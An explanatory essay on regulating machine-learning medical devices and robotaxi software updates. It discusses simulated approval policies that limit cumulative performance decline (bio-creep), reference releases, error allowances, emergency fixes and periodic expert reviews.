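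Critics and defenders also disagree about using old devices as comparators. The American Hospital Association (2018) quoted the FDA's commissioner as saying that nearly 20% of clearances relied on a device more than ten years old. He said this did not make the new products unsafe but could mean that some were not improving. Industry representatives replied in Assembly Magazine that older devices come with extensive performance data. Comparing each new product directly with the same old device also protects against bio-creep, because small losses cannot accumulate through a chain of comparisons. The FDA proposed letting makers show instead that a device meets modern performance criteria, which would also avoid the chain and could require improvement.

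### Approval policies for a changing algorithm

Chains form much faster with software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a maker that regularly proposes new versions of an algorithm for telling sick patients from healthy ones. It judged each version on its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was at most five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

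The simplest policy approves every proposed update. A second tests each proposal against the last approved version, and a third tests it against the first, both with a 5% error rate. Feng and colleagues also designed two policies that limit bad approvals. They counted an approval as bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, even if it was acceptable compared with the latest.

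The stricter of these two policies rations the permitted error as follows:

1. The regulator sets a limit for a moving window of 15 periods. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window could be at most 0.2.
2. Each proposal receives a share of that limit as its permitted error rate. If the maker proposes a version every period and the shares are equal, each gets about 1.3%.
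3. The regulator tests the proposal against the approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full share, because a bad version can win approval only by wrongly passing the first comparison that it should fail.
4. If the data are inconclusive, the regulator tests again as more arrive, for five periods in most of the simulations. The share has to cover all of these looks, as in a group-sequential trial.
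5. Once a test has dropped out of the 15-period window, its share becomes available for new proposals.

Without a moving window, the policy would keep using its allowance and never recover any of it. The tests would eventually become so strict that hardly any version could pass.

The other rationing policy raises the permitted number of bad approvals in the window from 0.2 to 0.4 when a version proves better than the previous benchmark. That version becomes the new benchmark, and a second new benchmark raises the number to 0.6. Approvals that don't set a new benchmark leave the number unchanged, because a maker could otherwise raise it by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

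### What happened under each policy

In one simulation, every proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. In another, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternately declined and improved for ten periods at a time. The results were as follows, with bad approvals averaged over the runs and taken from the worst window:

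| Policy | Bad approvals, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Bad approvals, ups and downs | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Compare with last version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Compare with first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| Ration errors | 0.00 | 77.8% | 0.00 | 79.9% |
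| Ration errors, reward progress | 0.00 | 77.7% | 0.00 | 79.9% |
| Never update | 0.00 | 78.8% | 0.00 | 69.7% |

When each update performed slightly worse than the last, about nine updates still passed a test that compared each one only with the version before it. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points overall, more than the five-point margin was supposed to allow.

Comparing updates with the first version prevented most of that decline but worked badly in the other simulation. The first version there was poor, so a later update could undo much of the progress made since and still pass. A robotaxi company that compares each release only with human drivers has the same problem.

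Only the two rationing policies did well in both simulations. But Feng and colleagues ran each simulation just 50 times, so a policy that led to no bad approvals in those runs could still lead to one in up to about 6% of runs.

Rationing also delays good updates. When the maker retrained on a steadily growing dataset, sensitivity averaged 82.5% over the whole run under both rationing policies and 92.2% when the regulator approved everything. All three policies ended at about 95%, but patients had a less sensitive algorithm in the meantime under rationing.

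### When the better version keeps changing

These error limits depend on the ranking of versions being fairly stable. The policies can still work when conditions change, as long as the same version remains better. In a simulation of this case, the stricter rationing policy made only 0.02 bad approvals in its worst window.

The approval policy failed when the better of the two versions kept changing. Each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but better at certain times, and the policy sometimes approved it because of its results at those times. Sensitivity ended at 63.3%, but would have ended at 77.3% if the maker had never updated. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was much smaller, with sensitivity at 68.7% with updates and 71.2% without.

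Feng and colleagues call error control in this situation "extremely difficult", because past data are of little use for predicting the future. Even defining an error is hard, since a version that looks like a mistake this month may be the better one next month. A driving release that is better in snow but worse among summer cyclists would pose the same problem. The company should therefore rerun the old and new releases on current scenarios every month. If their ranking keeps reversing, it needs separate comparisons for different conditions, because a single average will depend mainly on the season.

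A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), addresses changing patient populations by running several approval policies side by side and giving more weight to those that have recently led to fewer errors. One policy refers every patient to a doctor instead of making a prediction, which is assumed to carry a fixed loss. If the population changes by no more than a stated amount between periods, the average loss can't exceed that fixed loss plus a chosen margin.

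Feng tested the learning method on ten years of intensive-care records, using an algorithm that predicted which patients would die in hospital. Without retraining, the algorithm's error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10, so keeping an old version has risks too. Retraining every quarter and approving every new version gave the lowest average error score, 0.075, while the learning method kept the score at around 0.08. Approving everything worked here because the retrained versions were good, which a regulator could not have known beforehand.

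In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) study a narrower kind of update, which uses new data to fine-tune an existing model's predictions. They also seek performance guarantees, because frequent updating can overfit a model to recent data.

Feng's guarantee depends on having a safe alternative to the algorithm, which driving lacks. A hospital can ignore the algorithm and ask a doctor, but a driverless car on a freeway still has to get somewhere safe. A company can suspend service in a district, but that is slower and less targeted. The method also needs the correct answer for every case soon after the decision. Its guarantee covers only average loss, so a safe spring could offset a dangerous winter.

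### A reference release and a total allowance

A robotaxi company could adapt the rationing policy by keeping one thoroughly assessed release as a reference and testing every new release against both it and the one now on the road. In the specimen change control plan, a retrained network's simulation failure rate may be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the reference release's. With a fixed reference, that limit covers the total increase over 26 updates, whereas the failure rate could rise by up to 13 points if each update became the reference for the next.

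The company should replace the reference only with a release that has proved better, as with the benchmarks in the simulation study. The new release has to prove this on fresh scenarios. Choosing the release with the highest past score would favour releases that scored well by luck, and later releases would then look worse than they are.

The regulator would also need to limit mistaken approvals. If 26 releases in a row were each worse than the reference by exactly the margin, and each had a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 48%. To keep the expected number of such mistakes to 0.1 a year, each test could have an error rate of at most 0.38%. This would raise the number of simulations per release from about 15,700 to 24,600, which seems feasible.

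The test needs more simulations as the reference ages, because newer networks will probably behave less like it. If the verdicts for the two releases differed on 15% of scenarios instead of 5%, the test would need about 74,000 simulations.

The allowance for worsening should apply to the total change since the reference, not to each update. If a 10% annual increase in the crash rate were divided among 26 releases, each could raise the rate by about 0.37%, far too little for any test to detect. The regulator should also set separate allowances for different harms. In the simulated medical algorithm, small gains on one measure helped hide larger losses on the other. A driving release might have fewer rear-end collisions but fail to detect pedestrians more often.

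### Rare crashes, new hardware and urgent fixes

A reference release is most useful in simulation, because crashes on the road are too rare for a precise comparison. If the company's fleet drove five million miles a week and 20% of its cars stayed on the reference release for a year, those cars would drive 52 million miles and have about 35 injury crashes. The company could then reliably detect an injury crash rate roughly 70% higher in the rest of the fleet, but not one 20% higher. Keeping cars on the reference release would also leave known faults on the road, such as a failure to recognise closed freeway lanes, when a correction was available.

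Adding up a whole year's crashes works better. If every fortnightly release were 2% worse than the last, the fleet would have about 230 injury crashes in the first year instead of 174. Comparing that year with the one before would reveal the increase about four times in five if roads, mileage and reporting had stayed the same, but by then about 56 extra injury crashes would have happened. Even a yearly total could not show that serious-injury crashes were becoming more likely, since the fleet has only two or three of them a year.

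New hardware can make the reference release unusable. An old network may need cameras that the company no longer installs, or a computer that its new cars don't have. The company should therefore replace the reference release while it can still run both the old and new systems. It can simulate the same situations with the reference on the old hardware and a new release on the new hardware, then make the new release the reference.

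Any worsening that this test can't rule out should count against the allowance. If the new release might be up to 0.3 points worse than the old reference, later releases should have only 0.2 of the original 0.5 points left. Testing for a 0.2-point margin takes more than six times as many simulations as testing for 0.5, so the company has a good reason to run a precise comparison when it switches references. It should also keep some fixed requirements, such as a maximum failure rate for stopping at crossings, because it can check these without running the old software.

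Under strict rationing, a company could use up its allowance on routine updates and be unable to release an urgent fix for a dangerous fault. To prevent this, the regulator could reserve part of the year's allowance for emergencies. The company could then release a fix after testing for the fault and its most likely side effects, under a temporary approval that expires after, say, 30 days unless the release passes the full comparison. The release should not become the reference until it passes.

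The company should first consider restricting service or returning to an earlier release. The simulated policies never return to an older version, but a fleet operator needs that option. Temporary approval should cover only changes needed for the fix, since the company might otherwise add an untested feature to an urgent release.

### Starting again every year or two

Feng and colleagues concluded that their rationing policies can't control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates. They suggested that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, and the automatic policy could handle the updates in between. For a fleet that is updated every two weeks, a yearly analysis may be more sensible, because two years would allow 52 updates.

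The reviewers would examine the current release as if the company were applying for the first time. They would check whether the safety case still describes the present software and traffic, whether the scenario library includes new hazards, and whether good simulation results have coincided with fewer injuries. They should also test combinations of parts that earlier reviews approved separately, which nobody did with the ASR XL hip. A large hardware change or a move onto freeways should bring the review forward, but an urgent fix need not wait for the review.

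A yearly review can restart the decline if it resets the reference. If each review accepts a release with a 10% higher crash rate and makes it the new reference, the crash rate could be 2.6 times the original after ten years. The review should keep the old reference unless the new release has proved better. If there is a good reason to accept a worse release, the regulator should state publicly how much worse it may be and why.
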